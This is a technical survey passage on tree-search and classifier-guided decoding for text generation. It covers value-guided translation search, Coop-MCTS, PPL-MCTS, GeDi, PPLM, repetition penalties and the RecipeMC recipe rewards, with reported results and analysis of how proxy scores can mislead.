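### Translation scores that need a reference

Leblond and colleagues tried several translation decoders. The simplest is best-of-n. Value-guided beam search keeps the usual beam but ranks unfinished translations by a mix of log-probability and the score that a value network predicts for them. Their tree search uses the translation model as the prior and the value network to evaluate leaves.

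Beam search did best on BLEU and BERTScore, but its competitors, including tree search, beat it on Multilingual BERTScore. BLEU and BERTScore compare the translation with a reference, which is a human translation of the same sentence. BERTScore matches each token of the translation to the most similar token of the reference, using the internal representations of the language model BERT, so it can give credit for a synonym. Multilingual BERTScore makes a similar comparison between the translation and the original sentence, so it needs no reference.

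The explanation is that the value network has to predict a score that depends on a human translation, but its only inputs are the source sentence and the unfinished translation. During training, the program has the human translation and can calculate the score that the network should learn to predict. When someone uses the system on a new sentence, there is no human translation from which to calculate the score.

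Suppose translators render a German sentence as "the talks broke down" half the time and as "negotiations collapsed" the other half. Suppose also that a translation scores 1 if the reference uses the same wording and 0.2 if it uses the other. Whichever reference the test set contains, one wording scores five times as high as the other. But a perfectly trained value network would predict 0.6 for both, the average over the possible references. Its predictions can still help the search reject a bad translation, but they can't show which of two good ones will match the reference. More simulations or a larger network wouldn't help, because neither would reveal which wording the reference uses.

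Beam search has the same handicap, but it may already make good use of the available information. The translation model learned from human translations, so its probabilities estimate which wording a translator would choose. If 60% of translators wrote "the talks broke down", that wording would be more probable than the alternative and would also have a higher expected score, 0.68 against 0.52. Freitag and colleagues make this reasoning explicit with minimum Bayes risk decoding, which samples many translations from the model, treats them as stand-ins for the reference, and picks the translation that scores best against them on average.

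Multilingual BERTScore compares a translation with its source text. The program has both, so it can compute the exact score of any finished translation, and the value network has all the information needed to predict the score of an unfinished one.

It is less clear that a higher Multilingual BERTScore is desirable. For English to German, model output scores 83.40 and the human translations score 81.36, probably because human translators rephrase more freely, while the score favors text that stays close to the source token by token. Once a system scores above human translators, a further gain is weak evidence of a better translation. When Leblond and colleagues optimised this score, agreement with human translators changed only slightly. BLEU fell from 27.75 to 27.17 for English to German and rose from 39.24 to 40.31 for English to French.

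### Searching only during training

A program can also get around the missing reference by searching only during training, when a reference is available. Parker and Chen (2020) did this a year earlier for German-to-English translation in *Neural Machine Translation with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, following the method of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor. For each token, the program runs 100 simulations over the 50 most probable candidates. When a simulation reaches the end of a translation, the program backs up the true BLEU score, calculated from the reference. Training then moves the model's probabilities towards the visit counts, so the model learns to give higher probability to the tokens that the search visited most.

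They tested the trained model with greedy decoding because running the tree search on the whole test set would have taken too long. It scored 27.29 BLEU, up from 22.32 for the model they started from. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which samples whole translations and reinforces those with high BLEU, reached 26.96, so most of the improvement did not require tree search.

Parker and Chen tested whether the remaining gap existed only because the tree search used more computation. They gave the reinforcement learning batches of 27,200 sentences, against 256 for the search, which made the running times about equal. Reinforcement learning then scored 27.79 on the validation set, still below the search's 28.37. They also removed the value network from the search, so that it scored only finished translations, and got 28.26, which means the network had added only 0.11. This fits the later finding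 about hidden references, but such a small difference in one experiment is weak evidence either way.

### Dead ends and the human-or-machine discriminator

Scialom and colleagues (2021), in *To Beam Or Not To Beam*, replaced translation scores with a discriminator trained to tell human text from machine text. The discriminator needs only the source and the candidate text at decoding time. Earlier systems had used such a discriminator to re-rank either finished texts or the beam at each step. Scialom and colleagues point out that every text in the beam can come to look machine-written, and the decoder then cannot recover because it cannot return to an earlier word.

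Their tree search, Coop-MCTS, can abandon a branch and start another. It selects nodes with PUCT, expands them with the tokens that top-p sampling would keep, and uses the discriminator to score unfinished text directly, without rollouts. The backup step stores the maximum score instead of the average. The argument for this, which depends on a reliable discriminator, is that the scores get more accurate as the text grows. If a long text looks human, its opening must have been good too, but a text that turns out badly may still have had a good opening.

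In one example, the system had to write a question whose answer is "Super Bowl". For the first 16 simulations, the search extended a single question, "What was the name of the game that would have been known as …". In the seventeenth, it dropped that question and started again with "How". The new question was "How is called the American football game that determines the NFL champion?", which has a clearer subject but is less grammatical. The search could start again because the decoder had not yet emitted any of these words. Once the decoder emits a token, the search cannot change it, just as in beam search.

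Scialom and colleagues tested Coop-MCTS on writing questions and summarising news articles, using T5-small, a 2019 Google model. They counted how many outputs a discriminator classified as human-written. Because Coop-MCTS directly optimises its own discriminator's score, they also trained a second discriminator on the outputs of all the systems and did not use it in the search.

| Decoder | Questions, guiding discriminator | Questions, second discriminator | Summaries, guiding discriminator | Summaries, second discriminator |
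|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 15.2% | 15.0% | 8.6% | 8.4% |
| Re-ranking finished texts | 20.2% | 17.3% | 11.6% | 9.8% |
| Re-ranking the beam at each step | 28.1% | 19.3% | 16.6% | 11.2% |
| Coop-MCTS | 33.5% | 20.6% | 19.8% | 11.8% |

Coop-MCTS leads in every column, but its lead is smaller when measured by the second discriminator. On questions, its gain over beam search is 18.3 percentage points by the guiding discriminator and 5.6 by the second. Re-ranking the beam at each step is the fairer comparison, and the gains over it are 5.4 and 1.3 points. BLEU is only slightly higher than with beam search, at 16.8 against 16.5 on questions and 11.6 against 11.5 on summaries.

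Three professional English speakers also rated summaries on a scale from 1 to 5. Tree search raised coherence from 3.1 to 3.5 and relevance from 3.2 to 3.6. It lowered factual consistency with the article from 3.9 to 3.4 and fluency from 4.1 to 3.8, though the drop in fluency was not statistically significant. The discriminator rewards text that seems human-written, which can still contain factual errors.

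### Teaching the model what the search found

Scialom and colleagues then used the search for training as well. In their SelfGAN, the generator learns to imitate the texts that Coop-MCTS produces, while the discriminator trains on the generator's improving output. With plain beam search, the retrained model produced questions that the second discriminator classified as human-written 21.9% of the time, slightly more often than when Coop-MCTS decoded from the original model. Human ratings of its summaries also improved, to 4.0 for consistency and 4.3 for fluency. This reversed the losses caused by searching at decoding time, and the model kept the gains in coherence and relevance. Training for summaries took 26 hours instead of 2, but generating each text afterwards takes no more computation than before.

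Lamprier, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Cooperative Networks for Natural Language Generation*, found a weakness in this scheme. Imagine that the generator already writes exactly like a human. The best possible discriminator can then only guess, and gives every text 0.5. If the discriminator's score alone defines what the generator should imitate, all texts are now equally good, gibberish included, and the next round of training destroys what the generator has learned. SelfGAN does not go quite that far, because its search considers only tokens that the generator finds likely. The remedy of Lamprier and colleagues, who include the three authors of *PPL-MCTS*, is to make the generator part of the target:

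q(x) ∝ p(x) · D(x)

Here p is the generator from the previous round and D is the discriminator's probability that text x is human. If D is 0.5 everywhere, q equals p and the generator does not change. The target q is the same product of probability and score that Bayes' rule gives for steering, but here it is used to train the generator. Lamprier and colleagues prove that repeated rounds converge on the distribution of human text if both networks are flexible enough and each round trains them perfectly. Without perfect training, a round still brings the generator closer to that distribution if the generator matches the new target and the discriminator does sufficiently better than chance on both human and machine text.

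They could not sample from q directly, so they used tree search with 50 simulations per token to find texts that score well on both factors. With beam search at test time, the trained model scored 18.0 BLEU on questions and 12.4 on summaries, compared with 16.5 and 11.5 for the ordinary T5-small. When they replaced the tree search in training with top-p sampling, the scores were 17.5 and 12.0, and training for summaries took 8 hours instead of 32. Training without tree search therefore gave most of the improvement on questions. Using the search again at test time added 0.4 and 0.3 BLEU.

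### Which scores a search can improve

Leblond and colleagues concluded that the best decoding algorithm depends heavily on the score, and the other systems of these years support this conclusion. STRUCT could check each partial sentence against its list of statements, and Coop-MCTS could evaluate any fragment with its discriminator. In both cases the search could calculate, or at least estimate, the score from partial text, and the score rose. The search could not do this with BLEU at decoding time, and beam search remained the better choice.

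A search can raise the score it optimizes in unintended ways. The syntax classifier rated "girls tennis played the rugby" as almost certainly grammatical, and Multilingual BERTScore ranks machine translations above human ones. By 2021, tree search was a workable way to raise such scores, so the choice of reward mattered at least as much as the choice of search.

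## Guiding the search with a trained classifier, 2021 to 2022

The discriminator in Coop-MCTS judged whether a text looked human-written. Replacing it with a sentiment or emotion classifier lets the same kind of search produce text with a property that the language model has no particular tendency to generate. Chaffin, Claveau and Kijak (2021) first described such a system in *Generating texts under constraint through discriminator-guided MCTS* in September 2021 and published the full version the following year. They called it PPL-MCTS, for "Plug and Play Language - Monte Carlo Tree Search". "Plug and play" means a user can combine any language model with any classifier. The search needs only the model's logits, so it would also work with a model that someone else hosts, provided the host returns them.

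### GeDi and PPLM

Two earlier methods also steered a language model with a classifier, but neither looked beyond the next token or so. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) introduced one of them, PPLM, in *Plug and Play Language Models*. PPLM changes the model's internal activations. Before each token, it calculates how to change the model's stored representation of the earlier text to raise the classifier's score, and takes 3 to 10 small steps in that direction. The model then computes its next-token distribution from the altered representation. Without further constraints, this quickly produces what the researchers call "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples", texts that score well on the classifier but read badly to people. PPLM therefore penalises divergence from the original distribution and mixes some of that distribution back in.

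PPLM worked best together with re-ranking. Human raters found the intended sentiment in 19.3% of ordinary GPT-2 texts and 39.6% of texts steered by PPLM. Re-ranking ordinary samples raised the share to 41.5% without the drop in fluency that PPLM caused, and re-ranking PPLM samples raised it to 73.7%.

GeDi, by Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, avoids PPLM's repeated gradient calculations. It uses a small language model trained to write in two modes, for example as the author of a positive review or of a negative one. Bayes' rule turns this writer into a classifier. If the two modes are equally likely beforehand, then

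p(positive | x) = p(x | positive) / [p(x | positive) + p(x | negative)]

Suppose the text so far is "The soup was", which fits both modes equally well. In this invented example, the positive mode gives "delicious" a probability of 0.10 and the negative mode gives it 0.01, so adding "delicious" would make the text positive with probability 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 0.91. A word with the same probability in both modes, such as "served", would leave the probability at 0.5. One pass in each mode produces these numbers for every token in the vocabulary, whereas an ordinary classifier would need a separate pass for each token. GeDi then raises the classifier's probabilities to a power above 1 and multiplies the main model's next-token probabilities by the results.

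With GPT2-XL, a model of 1.5 billion parameters, GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token, compared with 0.060 for the model alone and 3.116 for PPLM. It reduced toxicity from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3, and raters judged its writing slightly better than GPT2-XL's.

### The PPL-MCTS experiments

Chaffin and colleagues tested the method on three collections of text: English Amazon reviews, French Amazon reviews, and English tweets labelled by emotion. They generated text with GPT-2 small for English and a French counterpart, belgpt2. The guiding classifiers, which read a whole text and label it, were BERT for English and FlauBERT for French. The method needs no fine-tuning for each new requirement, but they did fine-tune the language models on each collection, without labels, so that the models would write reviews or tweets.

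The prompt was the review's title for the English reviews and the first few words for the others. The search ran 50 simulations per token. On the tweets, at 23 tokens, each simulation included a rollout. On the reviews, at 98 and 137 tokens, rollouts would have taken too much computation, so the search used the classifier's score for the unfinished text. The classifier had been trained on fragments of varying length for this purpose. From one title about a Halloween film, the search produced a negative review that called the film "just plain stupid" and a positive one that began "ive seen this movie a few times and i love it".

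Like Coop-MCTS, PPL-MCTS can find texts that its own classifier overrates, so Chaffin and colleagues needed separate evaluators. They split each collection in half and trained the generating model and the guiding classifier on one half. On the other half they trained two "oracles", a classifier to measure accuracy and a language model to measure perplexity. An oracle will not share the guiding classifier's accidental mistakes about particular phrases, but it may still share a systematic mistake because it learned from the same kind of text, with the same labels.

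Even an independent classifier's labels can differ greatly from human judgments. When Dathathri and colleagues tested a GPT-2 that other researchers had fine-tuned for positivity, a separate classifier labeled 77.8% of its texts positive, while human raters judged 13.3% positive. The gap is very large, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the raters compared pairs of texts and could answer "neither".

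### Accuracy against fluency and variety

Each cell below lists the results for English reviews, emotion tweets and French reviews, in that order, averaged over 900 texts. Both re-ranking methods keep the candidate that the guiding classifier scored highest. Beam sampling is beam search with extensions drawn at random.

| Method | Accuracy | Self-BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPL-MCTS | 0.97 / 0.84 / 0.89 | 0.63 / 0.37 / 0.54 | 5.69 / 4.82 / 4.98 |
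| GeDi | 0.96 / 0.88 / 0.94 | 0.60 / 0.68 / 0.40 | 5.16 / 5.57 / 7.99 |
| PPLM | 0.89 / 0.67 / 0.79 | 0.66 / 0.19 / 0.23 | 2.84 / 7.31 / 8.30 |
| Re-ranking, 50 top-p samples | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.17 / 0.13 / 0.12 | 16.5 / 11.7 / 14.3 |
| Re-ranking, 10 beam samples | 0.97 / 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.73 / 0.48 / 0.67 | 3.82 / 3.88 / 3.91 |

PPL-MCTS clearly beats PPLM on accuracy and roughly ties with GeDi. GeDi's results depend on an extra training objective that makes its small model a better classifier. Without that objective, its accuracy on the tweets falls from 0.88 to 0.54. The highest accuracy on the tweets, 0.89, came from a GPT-2 with no guidance at decoding time. It was fine-tuned with the same extra objective on texts that each began with an emotion label.

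Re-ranking top-p samples gives the highest accuracy on English reviews and by far the most varied texts, but its perplexity is about three times that of the search. The high perplexity comes from top-p sampling with these small models, not from re-ranking. When Chaffin and colleagues chose among the same kind of samples at random, with better-scoring texts more likely to be picked, perplexity was also high, at 16.3. The search has lower perplexity largely because it always emits the most visited token, which makes it behave more like greedy decoding. A lower sampling temperature should have narrowed the gap, but they tried only 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and at 1.2 perplexity rose to 84.5.

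Beam sampling is a stronger alternative to the search. With only ten candidates per review, it matched the accuracy of PPL-MCTS on English reviews and had lower perplexity, though its texts resembled each other more. It also needs only ten runs of the classifier per review, whereas PPL-MCTS needs about 4,900 (50 simulations for each of 98 tokens). On the tweets, ten beam samples reached an accuracy of only 0.67. Perhaps none of the ten candidates had the right emotion, since there were several emotions to choose from and only 23 tokens to express one, whereas the search could steer towards the right emotion from the first token.

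### What French readers thought

Three colleagues, all native French speakers, rated 50 French reviews from each of four methods. They scored each review from 1 to 5 on readability and on polarity, meaning how well it matched the intended sentiment.

| Method | Polarity | Readability | Oracle accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 4.46 | 4.19 | 0.94 | 7.99 |
| PPL-MCTS | 4.43 | 4.05 | 0.89 | 4.98 |
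| Re-ranking, 50 top-p samples | 4.00 | 2.83 | 0.92 | 14.3 |
| PPLM | 3.74 | 3.12 | 0.79 | 8.30 |

The ratings confirm that the high perplexity of the re-ranked samples reflects poor writing. One English sample from this method, meant as a positive review, includes the words "they mostly in the 20's, 30's and 40's". Chaffin and colleagues conclude that the ratings support the automatic measures, but the two agree only broadly. For sentiment, re-ranking scores higher than PPL-MCTS with the oracle but lower with the readers. The researchers suggest that readers find it hard to tell whether a badly written review is positive, and so give it a middling score. A classifier can still label such a review from a few strong words. GeDi and PPLM also have nearly the same perplexity, but the readers rate their quality more than a point apart.

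The evaluation used three raters from the same circle and 200 total reviews, so small differences mean little, and GeDi and PPL-MCTS are effectively tied. But the readability gap between PPL-MCTS (4.05) and re-ranking (2.83) is too wide to dismiss for those reasons.

### Looking five or ten tokens ahead

Chaffin and colleagues also used the French reviews to test how much rollouts help. They stopped each rollout after 3, 5, 10 or 20 tokens, rather than running it to the end of the text, and scored the result with the classifier. Accuracy rose from 0.89 without rollouts to 0.94 with five tokens, enough to match GeDi, and to 0.95 with ten. Over 900 texts, that six-point gain is far larger than chance would explain. Longer rollouts added almost nothing. Self-BLEU hardly changed, and perplexity rose only from 4.98 to 5.18 at 20 tokens.

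The size of the gain and its early end both make sense if the main problem is that the classifier has to score unfinished phrases. "I would not" could continue with "recommend it" or "change a thing", and a few more tokens usually settle which. Looking further ahead mostly adds text that the search will revise anyway. The experiment covers only one collection and one short kind of text, so a requirement that depends on the ending, such as a story's plot, could well need longer rollouts.

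Rolling out ten tokens takes less computation than a full rollout, but it still adds a lot. If one run of the classifier takes as much computation as one step of the language model, each simulation goes from two units of computation to twelve. With this sixfold increase, the share of reviews with the wrong sentiment falls from 11% to 5%.

### A dial that works only near one end

The exponent α, which weights the classifier against the language model, is supposed to let a user trade accuracy for fluency. In logarithms, the score of a text is

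α · log p(c | x) + (1 − α) · log p(x)

When Chaffin and colleagues varied α, the results were roughly constant below 0.98, so α = 0.5 was not a compromise between the extremes. Between 0.98 and 1, accuracy and perplexity changed roughly linearly.

The reason is that the two logarithms differ enormously in size. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A text of 98 tokens with a perplexity of 16.5 has

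−log p(x) = 98 · ln 16.5 ≈ 275 nats

The classifier gives one probability for the entire text. Even if it considers the text almost certainly wrong and gives it 0.01, the penalty is only −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats. Weighting the two terms gives these penalties:

| α | Language-model term | Classifier term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 137 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 27.5 | 4.1 |
| 0.98 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 4.6 |
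| 1 | 0 | 4.6 |

A ranking depends on the differences between candidates, which are smaller than these totals but still large. For example, if two 98-token reviews have perplexities of 12 and 20, the first leads by 98 · ln(20/12), or 50 nats, in log-probability. If the classifier gives the first review 0.05 and the second 0.95, the second gains only 2.9 nats, so it ranks higher only when α is above 0.94. Among 50 candidates, the gaps in probability can be even wider.

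The useful range of α also depends on text length. A 23-token tweet with a perplexity of 11.7 has a negative log-likelihood of only about 57 nats, so α should start to have an effect at a lower value. Dividing log p(x) by the number of tokens would remove most of this dependence and spread the effect over more of the scale. PPLM avoids this problem because it mixes two next-token distributions, which are on the same scale, one token at a time. Its corresponding exponent works well between 0.8 and 0.95.

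Chaffin and colleagues measured the α curve on re-ranked samples of English reviews. The search itself always ran at α = 1, so the curve does not describe PPL-MCTS. Lowering α in the search would also make scores shrink as the text grew longer. At α = 0.98 and the search's own perplexity of 5.69, the language-model factor would multiply a score by about 0.7 after 10 tokens and by 0.03 after 98. The exploration bonus in PUCT does not shrink in this way, so it would increasingly outweigh the scores unless the program rescaled them.

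The exploration constant c in PUCT, another search setting that might control fluency, has little effect. Raising c from 1 to 8 on English reviews lowered accuracy from 0.96 to 0.93 and barely changed perplexity, from 5.61 to 5.57. A value of 3 gave the best accuracy in all three collections.

### Which classifier to search with

Guiding a search with BERT takes a lot of computation because BERT is bidirectional, meaning that it interprets each token using the tokens on both sides. When the text grows by one token, BERT has to process all of it again. In a unidirectional network, each token depends only on earlier ones, so the program can store the previous results and process just the new token. At 98 tokens, a unidirectional network makes 98 comparisons between tokens at each layer, instead of BERT's 98², or 9,604.

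In *Which Discriminator for Cooperative Text Generation?*, Chaffin, Scialom and colleagues (2022) compared both types and a GeDi-style generative classifier. They built all three from BERT so that only the type would differ, and used each to guide the same search on Amazon reviews and on news stories about four topics. As a baseline, they ran the search without a classifier, using the text's probability as the reward. The table shows accuracy over 500 texts, again measured by a separate classifier.

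| Guide | Amazon reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| None, text probability only | 70.8% | 86.6% |
| Bidirectional | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Unidirectional | 93.0% | 93.4% |
| Unidirectional, 100 simulations | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| Generative | 84.4% | 91.8% |

With four news topics, a search that ignores the topic should be right about a quarter of the time, but this baseline reached 86.6%, probably because the prompts come from real texts and already contain clues to the right topic. The classifier therefore adds about eight points on news. The original PPL-MCTS experiments have no such baseline, so it is unclear how much of their 0.97 on Amazon reviews came from the review titles.

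The bidirectional guide's lead over the unidirectional one is not statistically significant at the study's 1% level. The evaluating classifier was also a bidirectional BERT, so it may have favored the bidirectional guide. Chaffin and colleagues recommend the unidirectional type and suggest using the time saved for more simulations, since a search with it can run more than twice as many and still take less time. Doubling the simulations closed the gap on news but barely helped on Amazon reviews.

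The generative classifier was nearly as accurate as the others on real reviews, but the texts it guided scored about ten points lower on accuracy. It tended to favor the right class by a smaller margin. This doesn't matter for classification, where a score of 0.6 for the right class is as good as 0.99 because both are above 0.5. But PUCT compares the scores of competing tokens, and when these differ only slightly, the search tends to stay with the token the language model rates most likely.

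It also failed to save computation. It scores every possible next token in two passes, which saves computation only if the search examines more than two tokens at a typical node. But the search went deep along a few branches and left most alternatives unexamined, so scoring took an average of 1,685 more passes than with a classifier that scores one text at a time. To widen the search, Chaffin, Scialom and colleagues (2022) raised the exploration constant in the French version of the study, *Choisir le bon co-équipier pour la génération coopérative de texte*. With the constant at 15, accuracy dropped by ten points and scoring still took more than 600 extra passes. At 50 there were no extra passes, but accuracy was too low for practical use.

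### Repetition, and newer models

PPL-MCTS tended to repeat itself because a single probable sequence could dominate the search, and if the classifier also scored it highly, the text kept returning to it. Chaffin and colleagues borrowed their repetition penalty from *CTRL* (2019), a language model that writes in different styles according to a label in the prompt. The penalty divides the logit of every token already in the text by a constant, here 1.2, but a token that the model rates as highly probable can still be chosen. The GeDi experiments also used a penalty of 1.2 because greedy decoding degenerated without it.

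The formula printed in the *CTRL* and PPL-MCTS papers makes repeated tokens more likely when their logits are negative. Dividing a logit of 6 by 1.2 lowers it to 5, but dividing −6 by 1.2 raises it to −5. In *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, Hollows (2026) found that only 17% of the logits of repeated tokens were positive on the smallest GPT-2, so the formula would encourage most repetitions there. Krause and colleagues noticed the problem and shifted all logits before dividing. The Hugging Face library, on which the PPL-MCTS code builds, has multiplied negative logits instead of dividing them since 2019, so the code may well behave better than the printed formula.

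Adding the same number to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but it can turn negative logits positive and so change what the repetition penalty does. A setting of 1.2 can therefore have a weak effect on one model and a strong effect on another. The penalty also applies equally to loops and to repetition that the text needs. When Hollows had a 7-billion-parameter model write JSON, which repeats the same brackets and quotation marks, a penalty of 1.3 cut the share of valid outputs from 97% to 23%.

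Much larger models have since replaced GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, and many of them follow instructions. A current chat model will write a positive review if asked, so sentiment is no longer a demanding test of steering. Some later searches also use a value model instead of a classifier, starting with the work of Liu and colleagues in 2023.

Repetition has also become less of a problem. Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) report in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* that recent frontier chat models mostly need no repetition penalty, even with greedy decoding, but that open reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, still fall into loops at low temperatures. With the standard penalties, up to 4% or more of the reasoning models' outputs degenerated. Penalizing repeated sequences of tokens instead of single tokens stopped the loops in their tests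 without reducing the models' abilities. A tree search that favors probable continuations could run into the same loops with these models.

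## Hand-written rewards on a fine-tuned recipe model, 2023

RecipeMC (Taneja et al., 2023) replaces the classifier in PPL-MCTS with six hand-written checks. A classifier has to learn a property from labeled examples, but a few lines of code can check some requirements directly, such as whether the ingredient list for a chicken dish contains chicken. Because anyone can recalculate the rewards by hand, readers can work out exactly which texts the search favors, including some that the designers probably didn't have in mind.

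### The recipe model and its two tasks

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on RecipeNLG, which contains more than two million recipes from the web, after removing advertisements and recipes with empty or very short sections. Each training text gives the name of the dish, then the ingredients, then the instructions, with markers at the start and end of each part. Training on the three parts in several orders slightly raised perplexity on the test recipes, so the researchers kept the single order.

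RecipeMC splits recipe generation into two tasks. It generates the ingredient list from a prompt containing the dish's name, and the instructions from a prompt containing the name and the ingredient list. Running the tasks in that order turns a name into a complete recipe.

Without the search, the fine-tuned model left chicken out of chicken dishes and repeated itself. In their conference slides, Taneja and colleagues show a list that calls for a teaspoon of black pepper twice.

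RecipeMC runs 20 simulations per token, with an exploration constant of 1 and 50 children per expanded node. It generates each 30-token rollout by top-p sampling with p = 0.9. This takes about 600 rollout tokens per emitted token, or nearly 30,000 for an ingredient list of average length, assuming roughly four characters per token. The only drawback listed in the slides is computation.

### Six checks

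The checks use a list of 2,122 basic ingredient names, such as milk, eggs and chicken, which the researchers call constituents. To build it, they ran all of RecipeNLG through a New York Times program that tags the parts of an ingredient line, then dropped any name they could split into other names on the list.

The reward for an ingredient list is a weighted sum of three checks:

reward = 0.30 · name + 0.45 · repetition + 0.25 · end

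- The name check is the share of constituents in the dish's name that also appear in the ingredient list. A "Chocolate Apple Pie" with apples but no chocolate gets 1/2. If the name contains no constituents, the check gives 1.
- The repetition check is e^(−p−q). Here p counts how often a constituent appears again after its first mention, and q counts how often a whole ingredient line appears again.
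- The end check is 1 if the text has reached the end marker and 0 otherwise.

The reward for instructions has the same form:

reward = 0.50 · use + 0.20 · characters + 0.30 · end

- The use check is the share of constituents in the ingredient list that the instructions mention, or 1 if the list contains none.
- The character check is e^(−s/3), where s counts characters such as "!" and "-". The model tended to repeat these, possibly because some of the training recipes do.
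- The end check works as before.

Each check's score lies between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to 1, so the total also lies between 0 and 1. Taneja and colleagues set the weights without tuning them.

Most rollouts end before the recipe is complete, so the checks mostly score unfinished text. This is less of a problem for them than it would be for many classifiers, because the direction of their errors is known. As the text grows, scores on the name and use checks can only rise, while scores on the repetition and character checks can only fall, since later text can't undo a fault such as listing onion twice.

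### Three lists for a chicken dish

Suppose the dish is chicken soup and "chicken" is the only constituent in its name. The reward scores three flawed lists as follows:

| Ingredient list | Name | Repetition | End | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, no repeats, no chicken | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Complete, with chicken, onion listed twice | 1 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.72 |
| With chicken, no repeats, unfinished | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

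Most cooks would call the soup without chicken wrong and the one with two onion entries untidy, but their rewards differ by less than 0.02. Moving 0.03 of weight from the end check to the repetition check would reverse their ranking. The gap is also much smaller than the noise in 20 random rollouts.

In the table, the two onion lines are worded differently, for example "1 onion, chopped" and "2 onions, sliced". If the list repeats a line word for word, the repetition counts in both p and q, and the reward drops to 0.61. A chicken soup recipe that lists "1 teaspoon black pepper" twice therefore scores well below one that leaves out the chicken.

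It makes sense for the unfinished list to score highest, since it can still reach 1.0, while the complete list without chicken can't score above 0.70. But the end check can also make the search end a list without chicken when a score of 1.0 is still possible. Suppose the list has no chicken yet and the end marker is one of the candidate tokens. Stopping scores 0.70, while continuing scores 0.45, plus 0.30 if the rollout includes chicken and 0.25 if it reaches the end. If no rollout is long enough to reach the end, continuing has the higher average only when more than 83% of the rollouts include chicken.

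The more constituents a recipe's name contains, the less each one adds to the reward. Taneja and colleagues give the example of a jambalaya with sausage, shrimp, ham and chicken in its name. Top-p sampling left out the shrimp, and RecipeMC included all four. Each of the four adds 0.075 to the reward, whereas repeating one subtracts 0.28, so omitting three lowers the reward less than listing one twice.

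RecipeMC's jambalaya contains "1 lb chicken" and "4 cups chicken broth". If the program looks for constituents by simple text matching, as the description suggests, the broth counts as a repetition of chicken. A soup with both chicken and chicken broth would then score 0.72, while a soup with only the broth would score a perfect 1.0. A list with chicken as its only ingredient would also score 1.0. Only the language model's prior keeps the search away from such lists, because GPT-2 was trained on few recipes with one ingredient.

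### Fewer repeats than real recipes

The researchers compared RecipeMC with three kinds of top-p sampling on 1,000 test recipes, using the same fine-tuned GPT-2 throughout. The baselines were ordinary top-p sampling, a version that never repeated a sequence of four tokens, and a version with the standard repetition penalty of 1.2. The table gives the results for ingredient lists, with the real recipes included for comparison. F1 measures how well the ingredients match those in the real list for the same dish, and BLEU compares the wording.

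| Method | Name check | Repeats per list | F1 | BLEU | Perplexity | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recipes | 0.451 | 0.667 | – | – | 2.93 | 167 |
| Top-p | 0.443 | 1.724 | 0.572 | 0.155 | 4.17 | 247 |
| Top-p, no repeated sequences | 0.444 | 1.641 | 0.562 | 0.144 | 5.15 | 248 |
| Top-p, repetition penalty | 0.413 | 0.711 | 0.548 | 0.115 | 6.75 | 233 |
| RecipeMC | 0.513 | 0.192 | 0.597 | 0.210 | 3.96 | 190 |

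RecipeMC ranks first among the generated lists in every column. However, the name check is part of the reward, and the number of repeats is the p in the repetition formula. These two columns show that the search raised its reward, but they are not evidence that the recipes got better.

In a later experiment, *Recipes for Creativity* (Anderson, Verhoef and Zohrehvand, 2026) had a language model write recipes for a baking contest, keep the ones that scored best on a rubric, and use them as examples for the next round. Repeated search raised the rubric score from 4.00 to 4.71, but when four other language-model evaluations scored the final recipes for creativity, the scores stayed at about 4.1. As Anderson and colleagues point out, the rubric didn't include creativity, so this isn't surprising, but anyone who looked only at the rubric score would have seen steady progress.

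RecipeMC also repeats ingredients less than a third as often as real recipes do. Cooks repeat ingredients for good reasons, such as using butter in both the crust and the filling. Taneja and colleagues suspect that they penalized repetition too heavily, and the weights support this. An otherwise perfect real recipe loses 0.28 for listing butter twice, nearly as much as it would lose for missing its main ingredient.

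The name check is harder to interpret. Even real lists contain fewer than half of the constituents in their dish's name, so the matching must be counting many words that a list doesn't need or phrases differently. The increase from 0.443 to 0.513 is real progress by this measure, but it doesn't show how many chicken dishes still lack chicken, and the researchers don't report that number.

F1 and BLEU are better evidence, because the search didn't use the real lists. Both improved, F1 only slightly and BLEU by about a third. Some of the improvement may come from length alone. Top-p lists are 48% longer than real ones, and most of the extra lines match nothing in them. RecipeMC's lists are only 14% longer, probably because the end check favors stopping.

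### Longer instructions, more ingredients

| Method | Use check | BLEU | Perplexity | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recipes | 0.486 | – | 4.12 | 240 |
| Top-p | 0.709 | 0.067 | 7.95 | 485 |
| Top-p, no repeated sequences | 0.690 | 0.069 | 8.44 | 484 |
| Top-p, repetition penalty | 0.416 | 0.044 | 11.68 | 545 |
| RecipeMC | 0.768 | 0.080 | 7.34 | 441 |

RecipeMC's instructions mention 77% of the listed ingredients, compared with 49% for real instructions. But instructions generated with plain top-p sampling already mention 71%, so the search accounts for only about a fifth of the gap. The fine-tuned model writes instructions about twice as long as real ones, which leaves more room to mention ingredients.

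Real cooks also write "combine all ingredients", but the use check doesn't count it. Taneja and colleagues illustrate the task with a cookie recipe whose instructions contain this phrase and name only the chocolate chips. If the check finds butter, sugar, egg, flour and chocolate in the ingredient list, the instructions use one of the five constituents and receive a total reward of 0.60. Unfinished instructions that name all five would score 0.70. Exceeding the human level does less harm here than with repetition, since a cook loses little by reading each ingredient's full name.

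The repetition penalty had the largest effect on ingredient use, lowering it from 0.709 to 0.416. The prompt for the instructions already contains all the ingredients, so the penalty applies to them from the start. The instructions also digressed into variations and side dishes.

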